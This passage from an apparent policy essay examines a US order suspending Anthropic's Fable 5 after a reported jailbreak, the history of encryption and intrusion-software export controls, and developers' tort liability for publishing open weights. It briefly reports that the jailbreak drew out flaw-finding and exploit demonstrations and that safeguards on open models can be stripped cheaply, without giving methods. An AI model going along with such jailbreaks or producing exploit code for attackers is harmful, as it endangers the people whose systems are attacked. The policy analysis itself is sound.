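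Critics replied that the jailbreak had not given anyone a new ability. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Kimi K2.7 is an open model, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not have kept that ability from anyone.

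In an open letter reported by SC Media, more than 100 security leaders and experts asked the government to lift the order. They called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They described the behavior in the Amazon report as secure code review, which means checking software for mistakes, and argued that defenders needed such tools to fix old code before attackers exploited it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, criticized the process for deciding which models the government would approve, calling it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

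The two sides were partly judging different risks. The critics looked at the marginal risk of the behavior in the report, meaning what the jailbreak let people do that they couldn't do already. The government was also worried about what a better jailbreak might let people do. Hoefer gives the best argument for acting on that second worry, which is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

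The critics have the better evidence about the behavior that Amazon reported, though much of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has published no tests of its own. Neither side could be sure about the danger of a worse jailbreak. Nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of harmful behavior in Fable 5, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. If that possibility alone justifies an order, it justifies one against nearly every leading model, since Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks.

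### What people lost

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This is probably the number of people who could have used Fable 5, which had been out for only three days. Anthropic did not say how many had tried it or how many were Americans. All of its other models stayed available, so most users lost Fable 5's advantage over the next-best model for almost three weeks. The critics' own evidence suggests that this advantage was small for routine code review, though it was presumably larger for harder work.

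Some users lost more. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but Legion was a litigant, and access returned eight days after it sued. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the two models when it lost access, so the order interrupted an allied government's safety testing. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown also set back the cyber capabilities of US allies more generally. Nobody has published an estimate of how many software flaws went unfixed because of the order, or of how much money customers lost.

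The order also applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, except permanent residents. It must have excluded some of the people who could have helped to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such a ban bars most engineers at American labs from using their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents.

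### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens and permanent residents, but Anthropic could not do so at short notice without legal risk. Suppose a model has 10 million foreign users and a new nationality check blocks 99.9% of them. The other 10,000 would get through, and each could count as a violation carrying civil or criminal penalties. A company in that position would rather lose its American revenue for a few weeks than risk those penalties.

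Serving only American businesses would not have solved the problem, because they employ foreign nationals too, which is why the June 26 letter had to exempt the approved institutions' foreign employees. Advance notice would have helped more. With a month to prepare, Anthropic might have been able to verify some customers and keep serving them.

The shutdown went further than the order required, but the government may have wanted that. According to Sacks, officials had already asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it altogether. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a ban on foreign users alone would have left much of the danger in place. Export law gave Commerce a fast way to act, but only against foreign access. With no nationality check in place, the order led to a shutdown for everyone. Americans' loss of access is therefore strong evidence that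 a control can block more than its terms cover, but weaker evidence that officials misjudged how far this one would reach.

### Did the order change later releases?

The clearest lasting change was a new filter on Fable 5, which Anthropic trained to block the reported jailbreak and which does so in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Users therefore got back a somewhat weaker product when the order ended.

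The order's effect on Anthropic's plans for future models is harder to determine. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards before a broad release. But it had already worked with the government on such testing for nearly two years. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that, days before the order, Amodei had endorsed binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic would probably have made some of these commitments anyway.

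The evidence that the order influenced other companies is weaker still. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners on June 26 at the government's request, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presents this and the Fable order as parts of one emerging approval system. But an executive order of June 2 had already set up voluntary government review of new models, so OpenAI might have agreed to the delay without seeing what happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that skip the voluntary process. His warning shows that the government expects the episode to influence other developers, but it doesn't show that the episode has done so.

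Some foreign developers used the order to advertise their own models. The day after the order, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and promoted it as available across borders. The Japanese company Sakana marketed its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but Z.ai could not have built a model in a day, so the order at most affected when and how the company released it.

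The episode is only indirect evidence for developers of open weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, the order three days later could not have recalled the copies, and Anthropic could not have added a new filter to them. A government with the same fear would have to act before publication, when the developer has no record of real-world use to show in its defense. Consulting officials first might not protect the developer either. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch and still received the order.

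## How much did controls on encryption and intrusion software deter publication?

Export controls on encryption weakened many American products in the 1990s and kept a few scholars from posting code online, but they did not keep strong encryption off the internet. For intrusion software, meaning tools for breaking into computers, the main documented case of deterrence is one company's withdrawal from one hacking contest. Both controls covered software that people wanted to publish, so they provide evidence about whether controls deter publication that the order on Anthropic's hosted models could not.

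The best evidence of deterrence is a case in which a named person or company withheld, delayed or weakened something specific and gave the rule as the reason. Many of the claims about both controls were instead predictions, often from companies that wanted looser rules.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and private mail, but it also hides the messages of foreign armies and criminals from intelligence agencies. For that reason, the State Department licensed most encryption exports under the same rules as weapons until late 1996. Anyone could sell or use encryption of any strength inside the United States.

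The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's study of the policy, says officials wanted the controls to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption and, through license applications, to give them information about new products and influence over their design. Applicants for a weapons-list license had no guaranteed deadline for a decision and no right to challenge it in court, and officials could keep the reasons for a refusal secret.

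From 1992, companies could export mass-market software more easily if its keys were only 40 bits long. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1996 an MIT student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. The same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

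### Scholars who wanted to publish code

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program he had written for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible illegal export, then closed the case in early 1996 without bringing charges. The investigation could not undo PGP's spread. It may have deterred other programmers from publishing, but nobody knows how many programs went unpublished as a result.

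As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in source code and in written instructions. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish them. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the department called Snuffle a munition and told him he needed a license for all three. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself, because Bernstein had left out a component that anyone could get elsewhere. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department explained that it did not restrict the paper after all. Its earlier answer had left the paper in legal doubt for almost three years.

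Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing by then, and its rules treated posting code online as an export unless the site kept foreigners out. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Commerce told him in 1997 that its controls covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license, but would need one to export the book electronically if it contained controlled software. Junger never applied for a license. He stated in Bernstein's case that the earlier State Department rules had already led him to censor his work.

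These cases are well documented but few. The Ninth Circuit concluded that Bernstein and other scientists had been "effectively chilled from engaging in valuable scientific expression". It also found "ample evidence" that some people in the field were censoring themselves for fear of harming future license applications. The example it gave was weaker, because the National Research Council passage it cited described companies' incentive not to criticize the licensing process, not how many kept quiet.

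Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it failed the test for licensing speech from *Freedman v. Maryland*. Officials had unlimited discretion, the 90-day deadline no longer applied if they referred an application to the president, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who export encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it, and that the rules did not restrict printed articles.

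Neither case settled how far the government may go in restricting the publication of code. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) notes that the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it also said that national security can outweigh that protection, and it sent Junger's case back because the rules had just changed. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that the trial judge dismissed Bernstein's case because the government promised not to enforce parts of the new rules against him. The judge never decided whether those rules were constitutional. A case about model weights would also raise the question of whether weights are speech at all.

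### Weaker products at home and abroad

The controls had a much larger documented effect on commercial products, which companies kept selling in weaker form. Netscape's boxed web browser for the United States and Canada supported 128-bit keys, but its free download was limited to export-grade encryption because people abroad could download it too. Far more Americans used the weaker version because downloading it was much more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many would not.

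The council attributed these choices to cost. American information technology companies made about half of their sales abroad. Programming a second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting it cost much more. Many companies therefore sold everyone a single version that would pass export review, so the law weakened domestic encryption even though it set no limit on it.

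Some of the weakening of domestic encryption products may have been deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how, until 1998, the Clinton administration made it easy to export products with "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain, and difficult to export those without it. The administration had no power over what Americans used at home, but it hoped that export rules would influence what companies built.

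Other companies and programmers removed more than the law required. The rules exempted software that only checks a user's identity. Kerberos, an identity-checking program, also contained a small amount of code for keeping messages secret. Most sites that distributed Kerberos stripped out all of its encryption code, including the part that the identity checks needed. As far as the council knew, nobody had asked the government for a formal decision on a version without the secrecy feature. Another company told the council that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including identity checks, perhaps without knowing that those were exempt. Neither removal depended on the government refusing an application, or even receiving one.

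The council thought small companies were the most likely to leave encryption out entirely, because they had no export lawyers. Companies also complained about delays. One had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had told it that approval would be "no problem". The National Security Agency usually reviewed formal applications within a few weeks of receiving them, but a company might have spent months negotiating changes to its product before it applied.

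Some weak encryption outlasted the controls because web browsers and servers still accepted export-grade encryption for compatibility with old software. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick the two computers into agreeing on a key using 512-bit public-key cryptography, the maximum size in the old rules for easily exportable software, and then break that cryptography. Modern software was vulnerable even though it normally used much stronger keys. The researchers proved that the attacks worked but did not establish how many people had suffered from them.

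### The case that the delay worked

Defenders of the controls wanted only to slow the spread of strong encryption. They pointed out that much of the traffic intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. The council agreed that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in.

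Critics replied that foreigners could easily get encryption elsewhere. By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, argued that foreign products were good substitutes for American ones. But when the council examined the company's materials, the company had obtained copies of fewer than 10% of the products it had listed. The council read the brochures and manuals of some of the foreign products and found serious mistakes, such as a program that accepted a one-character key, though it did not think comparable American products were more secure on average. Its main point was that most people use whatever encryption comes with their ordinary software, so a long list of specialist products is weak evidence of actual use.

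It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the controls. Encryption was also uncommon in the United States, where it was legal to use, and the council concluded that low demand and export controls were probably both responsible. But the American market is an imperfect comparison, because the controls had weakened American products too. The council noted that major powers made their own encryption, which American export rules could not affect, so the controls probably worked best against ordinary users and less sophisticated targets. The value of the intelligence gained is secret, so nobody outside the government can weigh it against the controls' drawbacks.

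### Estimates of the economic cost

Estimates of the cost varied widely, partly because people disagreed about which sales encryption affected. The council said one could plausibly count only specialist security products, worth several hundred million dollars a year, or every computer product that might include encryption.

The largest estimate of annual losses came from the industry. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996), a newspaper brief, reports on a study sponsored by 13 large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T. The study forecast that American companies would lose up to 30% of an expected $200 billion in computer system sales in 2000.

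In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, put the loss from encryption controls at $35 billion to about $95 billion over five years. The lead researcher described the study as the first systematic estimate from outside the high-tech industry (Gillogly 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). According to a Stanford University account of the debate, the institute counted lost sales of encryption software, lower confidence in online commerce, lost sales of networking equipment and "spillover" effects. Only the lost sales of encryption software are a direct loss from the controls. The other losses depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved with better encryption.

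*Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, a news item that McCullagh (1998) circulated, questioned whether the institute's study was more than a set of best guesses. According to the item, the institute thought that adding a system of spare keys for the authorities would raise the total from $96 billion to $140 billion, an increase of about $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that such a system would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year. The two estimates may not have counted the same costs, but the institute's was more than four times the higher official figure, which suggests that its method gave high results.

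Elwell (2000) explained to Congress in *Export Controls* that lost sales also overstate the loss to the economy, because the workers and equipment that would have made the exports can make something else, though less productively. From studies of other trade restrictions, Elwell guessed that the real loss was 5% to 35% of the lost exports. The institute's $35 billion was not all lost exports, but if it had been, the loss to the economy would have been between $1.75 billion and $12.25 billion over five years. Elwell acknowledged that slower innovation could add to the loss, but considered that effect much more uncertain.

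None of these figures measured how many products companies withheld. They were also forecasts that nobody could check, because the government relaxed the controls in January 2000, before the forecast period ended.

### From permission to notice

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let people publish open-source encryption code without government review. Publishers only had to send the bureau a copy of the code or email its web address by the time of publication. The exemption covered code that others could build into commercial products without paying a fee. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a prohibited country. People who later used the code did not have to notify the bureau.

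The bureau estimated that a notice would take five minutes. KSSL's *BXA Notification* (2000), sent by an open-source project that August, was a short email stating that the project was publishing cryptographic code and where. Complying now took publishers almost no effort, and there was almost no chance that the government would refuse. The government still learned what people were publishing but gave up the power to stop them.

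Even a five-minute notice can be a nuisance when people change code constantly. In Bernstein's case, a government lawyer assured the court that researchers working together at a conference did not have to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. In 2021 Commerce dropped the notice for published code that uses standard cryptography, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption*. Commerce expected this and related changes to reduce email notices by 80%, according to JD Supra.

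### Intrusion software and the 2015 contest in Japan

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which dual-use goods to control. Each country writes its own rules, so the same international text can lead to different requirements in Canada and Japan. In December 2013 the members added an entry on intrusion software, roughly defined as software that evades a computer's defenses to take data or run outside commands. The entry covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

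Threatpost explains that the new entry was aimed at companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments. But security researchers often write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to convince a software maker that the flaw is serious. They may then send the exploit and an explanation to a company in another country so that it can fix the flaw. Under the new entry, that explanation could look like technology for developing intrusion software.

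The United States proposed its own version of the intrusion software controls in May 2015. The draft required a license for exports to every country except Canada, with no exemption for research or for reporting flaws. Officials would normally have refused licenses for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. Researchers and technology companies sent hundreds of comments, many calling the draft vague and dangerous to security work, and the government dropped it in July. Because the draft never took effect, the harms the commenters described were predictions.

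The clearest case of an actual withdrawal came under Japanese law, when Hewlett-Packard (HP) pulled out of a hacking contest called Pwn2Own. HP's Zero Day Initiative sponsored the contest, bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately reported it to the maker of the affected product. In early September 2015 it became public that HP would not take part in that November's contest for mobile devices in Tokyo. HP blamed the "complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses", according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. The contest lasted only days, and HP saw no clear way to get permission for each transfer in that time.

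HP had reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) states the figure as fact, and Dragos Ruiu, the contest's organizer, stood by it, but HP's manager would not confirm it to Threatpost. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, announced that the contest would continue despite the rules and asked for new sponsors.

HP had sponsored a similar contest in Vancouver that March, when the Wassenaar entry was already in place. Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* reports that HP's program had warned contestants to ask lawyers whether they needed export permission. Both Ruiu and HP's manager said that Canada's rules were much clearer than Japan's. The two contests differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that unclear national rules did more to keep HP away from Tokyo than the Wassenaar entry alone.

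The withdrawal was fairly short. Gorenc (2017) announced in *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo* that the Zero Day Initiative would hold the contest in Tokyo that November, with more than $500,000 in prizes. By then another company, Trend Micro, owned the program. The announcement came four months before the Wassenaar countries revised the entry, so the revision cannot explain the program's return.

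In that December 2017 revision, the members exempted technology that people exchange to report software flaws or respond to cyberattacks. The United States issued a new rule on intrusion software in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It let companies send most controlled items to most countries without a license, with tighter limits for certain governments and countries. The researchers' objections had changed both the international text and the American rule before the United States enforced either, so their predictions were useful even though nobody can now test them.

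### How far the comparison applies to AI

Critics of controls on AI often cite the encryption controls as a warning. An essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes the Center for Data Innovation's view that there was "little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". The National Research Council's findings contradict this, at least for the goal of delay. They instead support the warning that controls can achieve some delay abroad while making people at home less secure.

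The balance of benefits and harms may differ for AI. Encryption mainly protects its user, and the government mainly feared losing access to information. A model that finds and exploits software flaws can help someone attack a hospital or a power company directly, so deterring its release could prevent more harm than deterring the release of an encryption program did. The controls on intrusion software are a closer comparison in this respect but provide much less evidence.

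A strong AI model is also much harder to make than an encryption program. One student could write Snuffle, and a reader could type it in from a few printed pages. Training a leading model takes large numbers of expensive chips, and *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. A government can therefore identify the few developers that could train such a model and put pressure on them before they publish. This makes a control more likely to stop a release, whether harmful or beneficial. After publication the difference mostly disappears, because people can copy weights as they copied PGP. People who adapt published models also need far less money, and are more like the small software companies that left encryption out of their products.

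The availability of foreign substitutes was a weak argument against encryption controls, because few of them were convenient enough for ordinary people to use. The argument is stronger for AI, because most of the capable open models are already Chinese. If the United States alone deterred open releases, it would probably gain less time than it did with encryption, though even a few months could be valuable if software makers used them to fix flaws.

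Netscape's free download is probably the closest commercial parallel to an open-weight release. Netscape could sell Americans a boxed browser with stronger encryption, but it could not keep foreigners from downloading the version it put online. A developer that publishes weights has only the online version, so if Commerce ended the exclusion for published software and limited what foreigners could receive, Americans who rely on open weights would be held to the same limit.

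## Does liability weigh more on a developer who publishes weights?

Liability probably weighs more on a wealthy company that publishes weights than on one that offers only hosted access, because the publisher has fewer ways to prevent harm after release or to recover the cost of that harm from users. But victims may struggle to prove that a published model caused their injury, and a laboratory with few assets has little to lose from a judgment it cannot pay.

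Export controls and licensing rules can stop a developer from releasing a model, whereas under liability rules the developer can release it and a court decides, perhaps years later, whether the developer must pay damages. In the United States, liability rules come mostly from tort law, the largely judge-made state law on wrongful injuries. The first major group of tort suits over general-purpose models concerns hosted chatbots, so predictions about liability for published weights rest mainly on analogies.

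### Responsibility for someone else's crime

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) states that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. A Lawfare essay explains that developers owe this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, and that the duty covers storing and releasing a model as well as building it.

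Suppose a criminal downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A victim generally needs to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact course of events, so it might not help the developer to argue that it could not have foreseen this attack. A general-purpose model does have too many uses for anyone to list, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) concludes that the original developer is unlikely to predict every later modification. But the removal of safeguards is easy to foresee, since *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) reports that a determined attacker can do it for less than $200.

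A developer is less likely to be liable for an unexpected mistake by a respectable user. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. If the new version misdiagnoses a patient, the university may have to pay, but the original developer should not, unless it had reason to expect the carelessness.

The developer might also argue that the criminal alone is responsible for the attack on the hospital. That defense fails if the release was careless because of the risk of such a crime. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court recognized that an organization holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and use in a killing. But courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driver's licenses. A model that drafts emails is more like the car, and one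 that can design a pathogen is more like the anthrax. A model that finds software flaws is harder to place, because attackers and defenders want the same skill.

Causation may be the publisher's best defense. The victim has to show that the attack would not have happened without this model. A hosted provider may have logs of what the attacker asked for, but the developer has no such record when a criminal runs the model on their own computer. The developer can also argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model, which is an argument about marginal risk.

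Courts often require less proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was wrongful because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning would help a victim who knows which model the attacker used but doesn't know what the attacker could have done without it. It would help less if the victim can't identify the model.

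Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty gives developers a perverse incentive to publish weights instead of hosting the model. Under negligence, though, a developer that chooses the riskier kind of release without a good reason is more likely to lose in court. Strict liability doesn't offset the incentive in this way, because the developer's reasons don't affect whether it must pay.

### Strict liability and product liability

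People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

Existing doctrine makes strict liability difficult to impose when the harm comes from misuse. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell or distribute them, such as gun dealers. An activity also stops qualifying once it is common, as the development of powerful models may soon be. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it would still have to decide which model abilities should trigger liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability,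 the developer would have to pay for the theft because its model taught programming well.

Product liability covers defective products. Some of its rules are strict, but a common test for defective design weighs a product's risks against its benefits, much as negligence does. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one.

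Even if models are products, product liability applies only to those that a business sells or distributes commercially. It might cover a company that gives away weights to increase demand for its other services. Ramakrishnan concludes that it almost certainly would not cover a release with no commercial motive. This favors universities over companies, although both still owe a duty of reasonable care.

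Courts could extend product liability to noncommercial releases, but they might then make people liable whom they did not mean to include. The doctrine applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put a defective open model into a free app could be liable along with the model's developer.

### What liability adds to the decision to publish

Without liability, a developer has no financial reason to consider harm to others. In the opening example, publication was worth $20 million to the developer and $100 million to everyone else. If the expected harm to others were $150 million, a developer that faced no liability would still publish.

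Both negligence and strict liability would stop that release. They differ when the expected harm is only $30 million. If courts weigh harms and benefits correctly, they won't find it careless to publish a model that does $120 million of good and $30 million of harm, so under negligence the developer pays nothing and publishes. Under strict liability, the developer would withhold the model, as in the opening section, because it would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

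That mismatch is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability. The objection is especially strong for open weights, because the publisher collects nothing from most users.

Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would combine strict liability with a subsidy. The government would pay developers for the benefits their models bring to others, and developers would pay for the harm. This works in principle, but Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could administer it for a technology with so many uses. A general subsidy also wouldn't change how a developer treats particular abilities. If a piece of code could help either a defender or an attacker, strict liability would give even a heavily subsidized developer a reason to make the model refuse to write it.

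The main economic argument for strict liability is that it affects how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. A careful truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery endangers more pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call that choice negligent. Strict liability would make the driver weigh the scenery against the extra risk. Similarly, a developer that tests every model properly might still release too many models, because under a negligence rule it would not pay for the harm that testing fails to prevent.

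According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks a developer can't be found negligent if it took every available precaution before releasing a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find the release itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's view seems right for open weights, because publishing them is a single deliberate decision, which a jury can judge more easily than a driver's choice of route.

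Hosted providers can also reduce and spread their liability in ways that publishers of weights can't. Suppose a hosted model has a million users and causes $10 million a year in expected harm, $9 million of it through 10,000 users who want attack code and refuse to verify their identities. If the provider is liable for the harm, it can drop those users and recover the remaining $1 million by charging everyone else about a dollar a year. A publisher of the same model charges nobody, doesn't know who the 10,000 are, and can't take the model back from them, so it has to accept liability for the whole $10 million or not publish.

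Insurance could turn an uncertain loss into a known premium, but an insurer would face much the same problem. It could require a hosted provider to keep logs and screen customers, and base the premium on the provider's record, whereas a publisher could offer only its pre-release tests. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have refused to hold makers of non-defective components strictly liable for defective finished products, partly because nobody could insure against every use of a component. The risk from a general-purpose model may be even harder to insure.

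Insurance markets have failed before under uncertain liability. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that in the 1980s makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment found insurance unaffordable or couldn't get it. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different AI harms call for different liability rules, and they treat the availability of insurance as a key question.

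### Vague standards can produce too much care or too little

The opening section showed that an unclear duty of "reasonable care" can prevent a release that courts would have accepted. The legal scholar Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee showed in a 1986 article that vagueness can also lead to too little care. When nobody knows the exact standard, taking more care reduces the chance of losing in court, which encourages excessive caution. But a careless defendant may also win, which reduces the incentive to take care. Whether developers end up too cautious or too careless depends on which effect is stronger.

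Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million if a court finds its testing inadequate. An extra $1 million of testing would prevent no harm but would impress a jury, cutting the chance of losing from 20% to 5%. The developer's expected damages would fall by $1.5 million, so it would pay for the tests.

Now suppose verdicts are so unpredictable that the developer has a 50% chance of losing. Another $1 million of testing would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm but cut the chance of losing only to 48%. The developer's expected damages would fall from $5 million to $4.08 million. That saving of $920,000 is less than the cost of the tests, so the developer would skip them even though they would prevent more harm than they cost.

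A hosted provider can adjust to a vague liability standard in small steps after release, which a developer can't do once its weights are public. If juries regard hosted access as much safer, the surest way for a developer to look careful is not to publish the weights. An overly cautious open developer is therefore more likely to withhold a model than to spend more on precautions.

Liability can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities. A developer that finds them has created evidence for a future plaintiff, perhaps enough to support punitive damages, which courts award to punish rather than compensate. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious problem because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be backed by regulation to check, before any harm occurs, whether developers are investigating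 those risks properly.

### Damages that nobody can pay

A developer can't lose more than it owns, so a firm that could not pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programs. For each program, the table shows the program's cost plus the developer's expected loss under strict liability, first as if the developer could pay in full and then with its loss limited to $5 billion.

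| Safety program | Cost of program | Chance of catastrophe | Total if it could pay in full | Total with loss limited to $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

A developer that could pay in full would choose the comprehensive program, but one with only $5 billion to lose would choose the basic program, even though the chance of catastrophe would then be ten times higher.

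Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer can escape liability altogether. With these figures, that depends on which program courts require. If they are known to require the advanced program, the developer complies, because it can avoid liability for $50 million, while the basic program costs $60 million in total. If courts require the comprehensive program, compliance costs $200 million, and the developer does better to stay with the basic program and risk bankruptcy. A demanding standard could therefore produce less safety than a moderate one.

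Weil has proposed addressing the problem with punitive damages in smaller cases. If a model did limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay extra for the larger risk while it still had the money. This depends on a smaller accident happening first. Ball is more pessimistic, arguing in *How Should AI Liability Work?* that managers tend to put extreme risks out of their minds and that liability alone gives them only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes.

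### Large companies, universities and small laboratories

The same liability law can deter a rich developer too much and a poor one too little. Suppose publishing a model carries a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm for which the developer would be liable. A company that could pay the full amount has an expected loss of $10 million, so it publishes only if it would gain more than that. A laboratory with $5 million in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $50,000. It would publish for a gain of $200,000 even if the release did far more harm than good.

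Ordinary lawsuits can reverse this. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a weak lawsuit that would cost $3 million to defend. That adds $300,000 to the expected cost, which is trivial for a large company but more than the laboratory's whole gain. The laboratory might then withhold a useful model for fear of legal fees, while giving little weight to the risk of a catastrophe.

A university may be the most cautious developer, because it may own enough to pay a large judgment but earn almost nothing from publishing a model. Its exemption from product liability would reduce its legal risk somewhat, but it could still be sued for negligence.

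Plaintiffs also prefer defendants who can pay. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company's use of Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for an American lawsuit, whether or not it was much to blame. Similarly, a large developer that publishes weights could be sued over thousands of modified versions it had never seen, while the small developers who made them might avoid lawsuits because they had too little money to be worth suing.

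### Should open releases get special treatment?

Ball argues that any liability regime for frontier AI would in practice be strict liability for open weights. A developer can always take stronger precautions with a closed model, so a plaintiff could always name a precaution that a developer who published weights did not take.

This is correct if courts treat hosted access as the safer alternative to every open release. But courts can weigh the benefits of openness, such as independent safety research. Ramakrishnan expects that once powerful models are widespread, publishing one with strong cyber capabilities may often be justified because it would help defenders more than attackers. Judges can also dismiss weak claims before they reach a jury. Still, a jury would hear the case after a disaster, with the victims in the courtroom and the people who benefited scattered across the world, so Ball's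 prediction could come true in practice even if the legal standard is balanced.

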